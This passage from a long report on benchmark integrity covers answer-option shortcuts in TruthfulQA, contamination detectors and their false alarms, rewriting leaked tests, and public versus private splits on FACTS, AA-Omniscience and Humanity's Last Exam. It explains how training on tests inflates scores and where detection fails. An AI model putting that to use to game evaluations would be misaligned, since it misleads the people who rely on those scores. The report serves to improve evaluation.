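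The risk is greater when a developer trains on the test's own answers. Namjoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine small models, using TruthfulQA's true and false answers. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer only 27% of the time, apparently because it had learned to recognise the style of true answers. Training on the 476 cleaned pairs raised this to 45%, still below chance, while training on random sets of 476 pairs gave 24%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly with the cleaned pairs. On 131 new pairs with a natural style, cleaning made no significant difference. These were classifiers and not chatbots, but the experiment shows how training on a flawed test can teach a model the test's style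 without anyone intending to cheat.

### Why a private copy would not help

Keeping questions secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but it doesn't remove a shortcut that the secret questions share with the published ones. Random sets of 476 TruthfulQA pairs had an average AUC of 0.715, the same as the full test. If the organisers had published half the pairs and hidden the rest, the true answers in both halves would have had the same excess of negations.

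Chandak's experiment follows almost exactly that design. The model trained on one half of TruthfulQA and scored 83% on the other, unseen half. An organiser who compared scores on published and private questions would find little or no gap and might conclude that the model had not overfitted. So organisers also have to audit the private questions for shortcuts, ideally before anyone uses them.

### Asking for an answer without options

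A more thorough remedy is to stop showing answer options, so that shortcuts in them can't inflate scores. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a judge model compares a free-form answer with the reference answer, as on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

To compare grading methods, the researchers first used MATH, where software can check free-form answers reliably. They measured each method's agreement with the software on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, while multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without seeing the options. DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference answer and 0.98 with one.

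People graded models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The best judge models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. On GPQA Diamond, models scored more than 20 points lower without answer options, and some changed places in the ranking. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

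Many existing questions can't be converted because only the options make clear what kind of answer is wanted. Removing these, along with questions that have several correct answers, cut the datasets by more than half and left fewer questions on subjects such as law and history. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the judge, for instance by giving several answers at once.

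Free-form grading can reintroduce surface cues through the grader. *The Illusion of Progress* examined ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words an answer shares with the reference. Answers of more than 100 tokens from the open model Mistral consistently failed on it, whether or not they were correct. Language models used as judges can have similar biases. Lin and colleagues trained one to grade free-form TruthfulQA answers for informativeness, and it tended strongly to rate longer answers as informative.

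## How well contamination checks work

A contamination check looks for signs that a model was trained on a test's questions or answers. The checks differ mainly in the access they need. A developer can search the training data, while outsiders usually have only the probabilities the model assigns to words, or just its written answers. A test's author can also prepare for a leak by putting a hidden marker in the test before publishing it.

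### Searching the training data

The most direct check looks for sequences of words that occur in both the test and the training data. It works well for long mathematics problems, whose exact wording is unlikely to appear anywhere else, but less well for short factual questions about public facts. A biography that states "Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010" shares eight consecutive words with the SimpleQA question about that award. A filter set to eight words would flag the question as leaked even if the biography was written independently of SimpleQA. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) gives a similar example. SQuAD, a reading test built from Wikipedia passages, overlaps with the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia.

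To show that a factual test leaked, a match must include something unique to the test, such as several of its questions in a row.

Word matching can also make the opposite error and miss a reworded copy. "Who won the Frank Rosenblatt Award for 2010?" shares no eight-word sequence with the original question, and a translation shares little except the names. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the routes by which questions reach training data, and these may not keep the exact wording. Searching by meaning finds more of these copies, but for a factual question it also finds pages that only state the fact. A clean result from word matching shows only that the searched data contains no near-exact copy.

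### Membership inference

With some models, outsiders can see the probability assigned to each token. Pretraining raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high probability might reveal that a text was in the training data. Researchers call this check membership inference. One common measure is perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens in a text, such as the bottom 5%, on the theory that unseen text contains more very unlikely tokens.

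A positive result shows that a text is predictable to the model, but a leak is only one possible explanation. A model that has learned who won an award will give the winner's name a high probability, whether the name came from an encyclopedia or from a leaked answer key.

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, tested how well such methods work when the right answer is known. They reviewed 50 papers, identified eight assumptions behind the detection methods, and tested three of them:

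- a model gives higher probability to text it has seen
- it can reproduce individual tokens of that text
- it is more certain about what comes next

For each dataset, the evaluation used 1,000 texts from the training split and up to 1,000 from a split the model had not trained on. On pretraining data, the methods did no better than guessing. For two models with about 7 billion parameters, their average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Other models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

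Fine-tuning data was easier to detect, but not consistently. With the same model, perplexity reached an AUC of 0.99 on one medical dataset but no more than 0.60 on another. When Fu and colleagues drew the seen and unseen texts from different subject areas, the result depended mostly on which area was easier to predict. An auditor who compares an old test with newer questions on other subjects could therefore report a leak that never happened or miss a real one.

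Small changes in wording can also change the result of a contamination check, according to the review of earlier work in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026). A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a question is uncontaminated, particularly if the question may have leaked in another form.

Reinforcement learning makes detection even harder, because it doesn't train a model to imitate a reference text and so doesn't directly raise the probability of that text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing detectors performed close to chance on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters whose reinforcement learning included test problems. This matters in practice because the large ZebraLogic leak in Olmo 3's data was in the reinforcement learning stage.

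Tao and colleagues propose asking the model to solve a problem, then asking for a different solution. If the model's uncertainty rises and falls in the same pattern both times, it is probably stuck on a reasoning path that training rewarded. The method improved the AUC by up to 30%, but they tested it on mathematics and logic puzzles. It may not work for a test such as SimpleQA, because a two-word factual answer has no long solution to compare.

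### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues use a clue that Wikipedia can't supply, which is the order of the questions in the published file. If the author shuffled the questions before publication, that order is arbitrary, and a model that never trained on the file should have no preference for it. Their test works as follows:

1. Join the questions in their published order and record the probability the model gives to the whole text.
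2. Shuffle the questions m times and record the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that the model finds likelier than the published one, and call this number b.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the published order scores higher than all 99 shuffles, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If four shuffles score higher than the published order, p = 0.05. An auditor who tests 100 models that never saw the file should expect about one false alarm at a threshold of p ≤ 0.01.

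With m shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1 / (m + 1), so very strong evidence requires many shuffles. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) used a threshold of 0.0013, which takes more than 700 shuffles to reach. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a faster version of the test. It divides the file into segments (50, for example) and compares the probability the model gives each segment's published order with the average for its shuffled orders. A standard statistical test then checks whether the published order is more likely on average across the segments.

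The test's sensitivity was measured on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times. Those seven included a set of 1,000 TruthfulQA questions, for which the faster version of the test gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. In a follow-up with one to seven copies, detection became feasible at around four. Four copies were enough to raise scores in some of the experiments with planted leaks, so a leak too small for this test to detect could still raise scores.

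Oren and colleagues then audited four general-purpose open models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on the easy part of ARC, with a p-value of 0.001, which is only borderline given the number of tests. As a control, they also ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files for either BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. Neither model could have been trained on these files, so the questions in them were probably not in random order to begin with.

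The same problem may explain some later positive results. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several 7-billion-parameter models and reported contamination in all of them except the base version of Gemma. One of the flagged datasets was XQuAD, a set of translated SQuAD questions. If the file groups questions about the same passage, a model could assign a higher probability to that order even if it wasn't trained on the file, although this wouldn't explain why base Gemma passed.

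If a benchmark is properly shuffled, a positive result is good evidence that the file itself leaked, which makes this the best of the probability-based checks for factual questions. A negative result rules out very little, because fine-tuning a model on the questions in a new order leaves no preference for the published order, and the check doesn't cover reworded or translated copies. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark authors to shuffle their questions and state that they did so, since otherwise nobody can be sure the check is valid.

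### Checks that need only text

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so some checks ask the model to fill in a hidden part of a test item. A model can complete "the IEEE Frank ___ Award" because it knows the award, even if it has never seen the test item. Hiding the wrong options of a multiple-choice question gives better evidence of contamination, since the model is unlikely to have learned them from an encyclopedia.

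Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, ran this check on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They hid one wrong option, showed the model the question and the options before it, and counted a guess only if it matched the hidden option exactly. They used only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or at most five words. All three models correctly guessed far more hidden options on three older benchmarks than on questions the team had just generated from textbooks.

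The models still guessed some of the options in the new questions, which they can't have memorised. Islam and colleagues suspect this is because some sets of options follow a pattern. For example, if a question asks whether each of two statements is true, a model that sees three of the four possible combinations can work out the last. The older benchmarks could contain more such patterns, so the gap suggests contamination but doesn't measure it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites earlier work that found exact-match rates of 52% to 57% on parts of MMLU. These rates are hard to interpret without a similar set of unpublished questions for comparison.

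A failed guess doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the test questions, because the model may remember the right answer but not the wrong options. Rewording or translating the options before training on them also prevents an exact match.

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a more sensitive text-only method. They ask the model for the next token at 16 points in a text, with and without excerpts from three similar items in the same dataset. The excerpts usually help a model predict unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt its recall of memorised text. On 11 open models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, the method separated datasets in the training data from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95. Asking the models to continue a text word for word scored 0.73, and Min-K% scored 0.60 even though it uses the models' token probabilities. All the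 unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data, so differences in subject or style could explain part of the result.

The method didn't work on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token only about 1% of the time. Results for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models were unclear. On MMLU, all five models looked no more contaminated than they did on texts from 2026. Since MMLU has been public for years, this probably reflects a weakness of the method. Lau and colleagues attribute the result to strong models already predicting most of the text correctly, which leaves little for the extra excerpts to change.

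### Marker strings and planted questions

A test's author can make a leak easier to recognise by adding a canary string, a random sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else, to every file. Developers can search for the string and remove any document that contains it. Auditors can check whether a model completes the string or gives it an unusually high probability. A string of 32 random hexadecimal digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that completes it from the first few characters has almost certainly trained on a page that contains it.

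A model that can reproduce a benchmark's canary string, a unique marker placed in the benchmark's files, was probably trained on a page containing that string. But the page may not have included any test questions, since an article about the benchmark could quote the string too. Failure to reproduce the string is even weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the questions. People can leave the string out when they copy, reword or translate the questions, and a developer could delete it from the training data but keep the questions.

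Planted questions are harder to separate from the test. The author invents a few questions with arbitrary answers, mixes them in with the real ones, and doesn't score them. A model can't learn these answers from an encyclopedia, so planted questions avoid the main difficulty with factual tests. Suppose an author plants 20 questions about invented museums, each with a random four-digit number as its answer. A model that has never seen them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing each one. Its chance of getting at least one right is about 0.2%, and its chance of getting two right is about 1 in 500,000.

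The planted questions need either open answers or a comparison set that the author never publishes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that a model trained on invented texts could rely on their general patterns rather than on individual facts. If the questions have answer options, such patterns could help a model choose correctly without having seen the planted questions, and an auditor might wrongly report a leak.

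Planted questions can still detect contamination after light rewording, because the invented fact stays the same. But a model may be trained on too few copies to remember the answers, or may decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names. A developer who checks the questions against an encyclopedia could identify the invented ones and remove them. A model that fails every planted question may therefore still have trained on the rest of the test.

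### How often the detectors are wrong

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three probability-based detectors in conditions closer to a real audit. They used models with up to 27 billion parameters and recorded 335 verdicts with known correct answers. The detectors were right in 201 cases (60%), with inconclusive verdicts counted as wrong. In most cases the model had not trained on the questions, so a detector that always returned "not trained" would have been right about 65% of the time.

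Each detector failed in a different way. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspected questions with similar ones that the model has never seen. It worked well when both sets were drawn at random from the same source. But it wrongly reported that all three tested sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on practice questions from MMLU and from DROP, a reading test, probably because the practice questions differ in style or difficulty from the test questions used for comparison. It also failed to detect that all seven medical models had trained on MedQA's training questions.

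Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to avoid the need for unseen questions by having a language model write the comparison text. When the model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, as many as a typical benchmark might supply, its text was easy to distinguish from the real text, and the detector got 12 of 32 cases right. The detector got 23 of 32 right when the model had nearly the whole dataset to learn from, but a benchmark is rarely large enough for this.

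CoDeC, the third detector, measures whether an example from the same dataset lowers a model's confidence in a text. On average, it gave higher scores to datasets in the training data. But it gave similar scores to a dataset's training and test questions, so it could not tell which part a model had trained on. This is a serious limitation, because developers may legitimately train on a benchmark's training questions.

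Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. But error rates like these are too high to establish whether a developer trained on a test. CoDeC may still be useful for comparing many models on one dataset to find outliers worth investigating.

### Rewriting a leaked test

If detection is unreliable, a benchmark's owner might assume that the test has leaked and rewrite it, which is much cheaper than writing a new one. GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000 to write, according to Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*. They tested whether 20 ways of rewriting a test restore accurate scores, using ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and five benchmarks.

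They first kept only models that passed three contamination checks, including Min-K% and the order test. Then they fine-tuned each model on the test itself. In the mild version, they mixed the test with 20,000 other examples and trained on everything once. In the intensive version, they trained on the test alone three times. They scored each way of rewriting on two measures:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting.
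- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and the contaminated model get the same result.

A good repair should score highly on both fidelity and resistance. Leaving the test unchanged gives 100% fidelity but low resistance. Replacing it with an unrelated test could give high resistance but low fidelity. The table shows averages over the ten models for two of the benchmarks, with mild contamination. RepliQA contains questions about invented people and places. MPA combines several changes, including new wording and added context.

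| Change | TruthfulQA fidelity | TruthfulQA resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79.4% | 100% | 70.9% |
| Synonyms | 92.2% | 79.4% | 96.4% | 77.3% |
| Into Chinese and back | 88.4% | 80.6% | 99.5% | 71.0% |
| Into Chinese | 77.9% | 78.4% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| MPA | 71.6% | 83.4% | 95.7% | 87.1% |

On TruthfulQA, the leak changed the result on about 21% of the original questions. Rewriting the test with MPA reduced this to 17%, but it also changed the clean model's result on 28% of the questions, more than the leak had. Lighter rewrites changed fewer results but gave little or no protection.

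Some rewritten questions were also wrong. MPA added "in the United States" to the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?", which made the original answer incorrect. Someone would have to check every rewritten question, which removes much of the saving.

None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning gave significantly better resistance on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged. The other four methods had a language model write new questions based on the old ones. On MMLU, these raised resistance from 88% to between 91% and 97%, but fidelity was only 66% to 70%, so the new questions measured something noticeably different. For a test of specific facts, using these methods would usually mean asking about other facts, which is more like writing a new test than repairing the old one.

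RepliQA's answers are invented, so its results are also relevant to planted questions. Its high fidelity suggests that clean models could answer almost none of the questions in any form. If so, mild contamination let models answer roughly 29% of the original questions and 23% of those reworded with synonyms, but only about 3% of those in Chinese. Planted questions would then detect contamination much better after small changes in wording than after a change of language, so an auditor should ask them in every language in which the test may have leaked.

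The study's three contamination checks are a weakness because detectors often miss leaks. Some models judged clean may have been trained on the older benchmarks. RepliQA avoids this problem because it came out in December 2024, after the models were trained.

### What developers disclose

Access to the training data would settle many cases that outside detectors can't. In October 2024, Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models on a public leaderboard and found that none of their developers had disclosed the full training data. Some developers have reported their own checks. Oren and colleagues cite the Llama 2 team, which found mild contamination with MMLU, and the GPT-3 team, whose filter failed because of a bug. Such reports are useful, but they cover only the benchmarks a developer chooses, and outsiders usually can't verify them.

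Outside researchers could find the ZebraLogic leak because the Olmo team publishes its training data. A developer that keeps its training data private could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection can't yet replace open records of training data.

Outsiders are also losing some of the access they need to check for contamination. Lau and colleagues note that major providers increasingly restrict access to token probabilities. Some providers have also stopped letting users write the start of a model's reply, which Lau and colleagues' method requires.

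A published check is more informative if readers can judge how it might have failed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, recommends recording what kind of contamination the auditor looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector and how often it gives false alarms. The audit report should also state how long the benchmark had been public when the model's training data ended. A clean result applies only to the model tested, since later models may be trained on a web crawl that includes the benchmark.

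## Public and private questions compared

An organiser can check whether a model has overfitted to a test by holding some questions back, without needing the model's training data or token probabilities. The organiser writes one pool of questions, publishes a random part of it, keeps the rest private, and runs every model on both parts. A model that has memorised the published answers should score higher on the public part, while one that has only learned more facts should score about the same on both.

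The split between public and private questions has to be random, so that only chance can make one set easier than the other. If an organiser published the easier questions, or wrote the private ones a year later about newer events, even a model that had never seen the test would score higher on the public ones.

### Arithmetic, where gaps appeared

The best-known gaps come from school mathematics. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, a 2024 paper by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, introduced GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, which was by then a heavily used public test. Human writers produced its roughly 1,200 problems without help from language models. The team checked that the old and new problems matched on measures such as how often people solved them and how many steps the solutions took.

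Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k's new problems than on GSM8K. Several model families dropped at almost every size, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the gap. GSM1k was built separately rather than held out from GSM8K, so slightly harder problems could also have lowered scores, though they should have lowered the leading models' scores too.

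### The FACTS suite

Google released its FACTS suite in December 2025 with public and private questions from the start. Cheng and colleagues kept part of each test private to limit overfitting. The suite has four tests:

- Closed-book questions (1,052 public, 1,052 private), such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.
- Search questions (890 public, 994 private), which the model answers with the help of a search engine.
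- Image questions (711 public, 811 private), such as what locomotive a photograph shows and when it was introduced.
- Grounding prompts (860 public, 859 private), the same 1,719 items as in the original FACTS Grounding.

For the closed-book test, the team started from questions that reflect what many users want to know, then chose those on the least common topics because questions on popular topics are easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to each question with web search, and the team kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer. Five open-weight models then tried each question without search, and the team dropped it if any model's answer matched the draft. Three people checked each of the remaining answers.

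Answering the search questions requires several steps or obscure facts. Human raters wrote 328 of them, and automated methods produced the other 1,556. In the largest group, 932 questions, a description replaces a name, so that a question about John Lennon's birthplace becomes one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. All models use the same search engine, Brave, so a model can't gain from having a better one.

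On the image test, a response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts on a human-written list and does not contradict the list, common knowledge or the image. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave accurate responses to 46.9% of the questions.

Kaggle, which Google owns, runs all the evaluations. A model's accuracy on each test is the average of its public and private accuracy, and its overall FACTS score is the average of the four tests. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. Cheng and colleagues publish only these pooled figures, so their paper contains no evidence for or against overfitting. They also do not say whether they divided the questions at random, which a reader would need to know to interpret a gap between public and private accuracy.

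Pooling limits the damage from a leak but doesn't remove it. If a leak raised a model's public closed-book accuracy by 10 points, its closed-book score would rise by 5 points and its FACTS score by 1.25. Second and third place were about 0.3 points apart, and a lead of 2 or 3 points on one test's public questions would be enough to produce that gap.

### Google's models as filters and judges

Google used its own models to help choose the questions and grade the answers. Filtering probably lowers the score of the model used for it, because the questions that model can answer are removed. The team removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching. Among the questions that combine several Wikipedia pages, it also removed those that Gemini could answer with search, which left 268 of them after all the filtering. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest search accuracy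 of the 15 models (60.0%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the third lowest (63.9%). The filter is a plausible cause, though the paper does not test this, and Gemini 3 Pro still came first with 83.8%.

The closed-book test avoids this problem by using open-weight models as the filter, none of which compete on the leaderboard. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the draft answers, which may bias the test towards facts that Gemini can find. Human checking limits the harm from wrong drafts but can't recover facts for which Gemini found no support.

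Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the closed-book answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the search answers. Short answers with a reference leave little room for favouritism, but grounded responses leave more, so Cheng and colleagues average the verdicts of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5. They tested candidate judges on 320 human-labelled responses. The counts in this table follow from the reported precision and recall.

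| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Grounded responses failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (new) | 22 | 69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 58 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (old) | 48 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 49 | 54 |

The new judges catch far more unsupported claims than the old ones, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still passes half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 rejects more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

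Comparing public and private scores can't reveal a bias of this kind. Both halves go through the same filters and judges, so any advantage or handicap affects both scores about equally and cancels out.

### How large a gap has to be

Chance alone will make a model's public and private scores differ a little. Suppose a model's accuracy is p, and the test has n₁ public and n₂ private questions drawn at random from one pool. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of

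√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 times its standard error. For a model with 50% accuracy on the FACTS closed-book test, the standard error is 2.18 points, so the gap must exceed 4.3 points. The next table applies the formula to the other tests, again at 50% accuracy. AA-Omniscience v1 is the original version of that benchmark.

| Test | Public questions | Private questions | Gap needed (points) |
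|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS closed-book | 1,052 | 1,052 | 4.3 |
| FACTS search | 890 | 994 | 4.5 |
| FACTS images | 711 | 811 | 5.0 |
| FACTS grounding | 860 | 859 | 4.7 |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | 600 | 5,400 | 4.2 |

The smaller of the two question sets limits how small a gap between public and private scores can be detected. Even with unlimited private questions, a gap on AA-Omniscience v1 would have to reach 4.0 points to rule out chance, because the score on its 600 public questions is itself uncertain. By the same formula, the largest drops on GSM1k were about twice what chance would explain for a model near 50% accuracy.

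These thresholds are optimistic. If a model's true public lead on the closed-book test is exactly 4.3 points, the measured gap will exceed the threshold only half the time. The true lead has to be about 6.1 points for an 80% chance of detection. An organiser who tests many models also has to allow for false alarms. Among 86 models that had never seen the questions, about four would be expected to cross the 5% threshold by luck. Guarding against even one false alarm raises the closed-book threshold to about 7.5 points.

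A substantial leak can produce a gap below these limits. Suppose a model would get half of the closed-book questions right anyway and has also memorised the answers to some of the public ones. Only half of the memorised answers raise its score, because it would have got the other half right without them. It could memorise about 90 of the 1,052 public answers before its expected gap reached 4.3 points. For a model as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 76.4%, the number is about 160. A leak is harder to detect in a more accurate model because it adds less to the score.

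To detect a 1-point gap at 50% accuracy, an organiser would need about 19,000 questions in each half. Comparing models with one another can improve precision without adding questions. Much of the chance variation comes from one half having more hard questions, which affects all models. An organiser can therefore take a model's gap and subtract the gap of an older model that finished training before the test came out. If the two models have similar accuracy and disagree on 15% of the questions, a difference of only 3.3 points between their gaps is detectable on the closed-book test. This method works only if the models fail on mostly the same questions. If their errors were unrelated, the difference would need to be 6 points.

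Averaging the gaps across all four FACTS tests also makes it easier to detect training on the public questions. A model trained on all of them should score higher on the public questions than on the private ones in every test, and the average gap needs to exceed only about 2.3 points to be detectable.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience provides the most direct evidence on a current factuality benchmark, because its organiser publishes a comparison of the public and private questions. Jackson and colleagues wrote the original 6,000 questions with an automated agent that runs on GPT-5. The agent takes facts from authoritative sources, turns them into questions, and revises or discards those that are ambiguous or depend on the source's wording. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020, and dropped a question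 about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues also tried every question on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. People reviewed and validated the results.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing of the questions may suit other models of the same family. Like the FACTS filters, this would not produce a gap between public and private scores, since GPT-5 wrote both sets of questions.

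In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the benchmark, published 600 of the questions to help laboratories develop factual and reliable models. Tuning a model on them would therefore be an intended use, and a resulting rise in the public score would not show misconduct. Such tuning would still make the public score a poor guide to performance on the other 5,400 questions. The published set also averages only about 14 questions for each of the 42 topics, too few for comparisons by subject.

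Artificial Analysis replaced much of the test in October 2026. The new version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to its methodology, the firm removed the 600 public questions and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It also published a new public subset, but neither the methodology nor the launch announcement gives the subset's size.

When Artificial Analysis launched the new version, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower than the private ones. These results provide almost no evidence against overfitting to the public questions, for two reasons.

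The firm chose the public questions to give this result. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, Artificial Analysis (2026) says it "recalibrated" the new subset so that accuracy, hallucination rate and overall performance would be consistent with the private set. It had selected the original 600 questions in a similar way. For the models the firm used to match the public and private questions, agreement shows only that the matching worked.

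The 86 models had also finished training before the firm published the subset, so they could not have learned its answers from the published copy. The comparison is more useful as a baseline. Because these models scored about the same on both parts, a later model that does much better on the public part will stand out. Small gaps will still mean little, since a subset matched on one group of models will match less closely for new ones.

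A high correlation is also weak evidence about any one model. Suppose the 86 net scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. A correlation of 0.991 would then leave individual gaps with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If one model scored 15 points higher on the public part than on the private part, the correlation would fall only to about 0.989, and the average gap would move by less than 0.2 points. If every model had gained 15 points on the public part, the average gap would rise by 15 points, but the correlation would not change. To find overfitting, readers need each model's gap and its margin of error.

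That margin is wide for net scores because a question that changes from wrong to right moves the total by two points instead of one. If the new public subset is again a tenth of the test, or 300 questions, the margin for a model with 50% correct and 30% wrong answers would be about 10 points for net score and about 6 points for accuracy.

The old version allowed a more informative comparison, because by October 2026 its 600 public questions had been available for 11 months, long enough for new models to have trained on them. Artificial Analysis reports only that net scores were 2 points lower on average on the new version, with a median fall of 0.6 points. If scores on the public questions were inflated, removing those questions would lower overall scores. But they made up only a tenth of the old test, so the inflation would have to be 20 points to cause a 2-point fall. Removing the easiest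 questions also lowers scores, and the firm gives this as the explanation. The average fall was much larger than the median, so some models fell much further than most. Separate scores on the old public and private questions would show whether those models had overfitted.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set for detecting overfitting and gaming. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors to the exam made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models could not answer, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose 2,500 public questions and the private set.

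The main article gives neither the size of the private set nor any model's score on it. It lists models released after the questions separately, because their developers had access to the test. The most accurate earlier model scored 8.5%. Among the later models, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%. The higher scores could come from exposure to the test, but newer models are also usually more capable, and release dates alone can't separate the two effects. Claude 4 Sonnet's result shows only that access to the questions did not guarantee a high score.

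Private scores would be more useful now than they were then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 public questions from the exam. The exam's public questions had already been available for well over a year, so a score on the private set would help show how much of the rise in scores carries over to questions developers have not seen.

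Organisers continue to divide test prompts into public and private sets. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind test of simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. About 20% of its 544 prompts are public. The test measures reliability, not factuality, but it illustrates another limit of comparing public and private scores. The top five models get 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try. A model that scores 97% on the private prompts can't score more than 3 points higher on the public ones, and with so few public prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. For the best models, the split could reveal overfitting only on a stricter measure, such as how often a model gets all four prompts in a related group right on repeated tries.

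The prompts come in groups of four variations on one task. If an organiser publishes one prompt from a group and keeps the other three private, training on the public prompt may raise the score on all four. Publishing or withholding whole groups keeps the public and private sets more separate. The same applies to factual tests with several questions about one event or document.

### When the two parts agree

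If an organiser finds no gap between a model's scores on public and private questions, and the sample is large enough to detect one, the model may not have overfitted to the public questions. Several kinds of gaming would also leave no gap.

A developer can raise public and private scores together by making a model guess more often, because guessing can raise accuracy on any question. Tuning a model to the judge's preferences, or to clues in the answer options, also raises scores on private questions of the same form, as does choosing the best of many variants by their pooled score. A leak can also raise scores on similar private questions, as it did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with a reasoning test.

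The public questions may also be too new to show a gap. A model's training data usually ends months before its release, so pretraining can't cause a gap until developers train on data collected after the questions were published. Organisers should therefore repeat the comparison for each new model and report how long the questions had been public when its training data ended. Where developers don't disclose that date, outsiders can use the release date only as a rough substitute.

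Finally, the private questions may have leaked. To test a commercial model, an organiser normally has to send the questions to the company's servers. A full run of the FACTS suite sends 3,716 private prompts to each developer. The organiser withholds the reference answers, but a developer who kept the closed-book questions could look up most of the answers, since they all appear in Wikipedia. Training on both the public and private questions would raise both scores and leave no gap between them. This risk calls for caution, but it is not evidence that any company has done so. Contracts that forbid storing the prompts reduce the risk if the company keeps to them.

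An organiser can rule out this last possibility for open-weight models by running them on its own computers, so that the private questions never reach the developer. For commercial models, the organiser could divide the private questions again and keep one part unused until it suspects a leak. A model that had trained on the exposed private questions should then do worse on the unused ones. Each unused part works only once per developer, because testing a model on it exposes those questions too.

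## Tests whose questions are revised, replaced or generated

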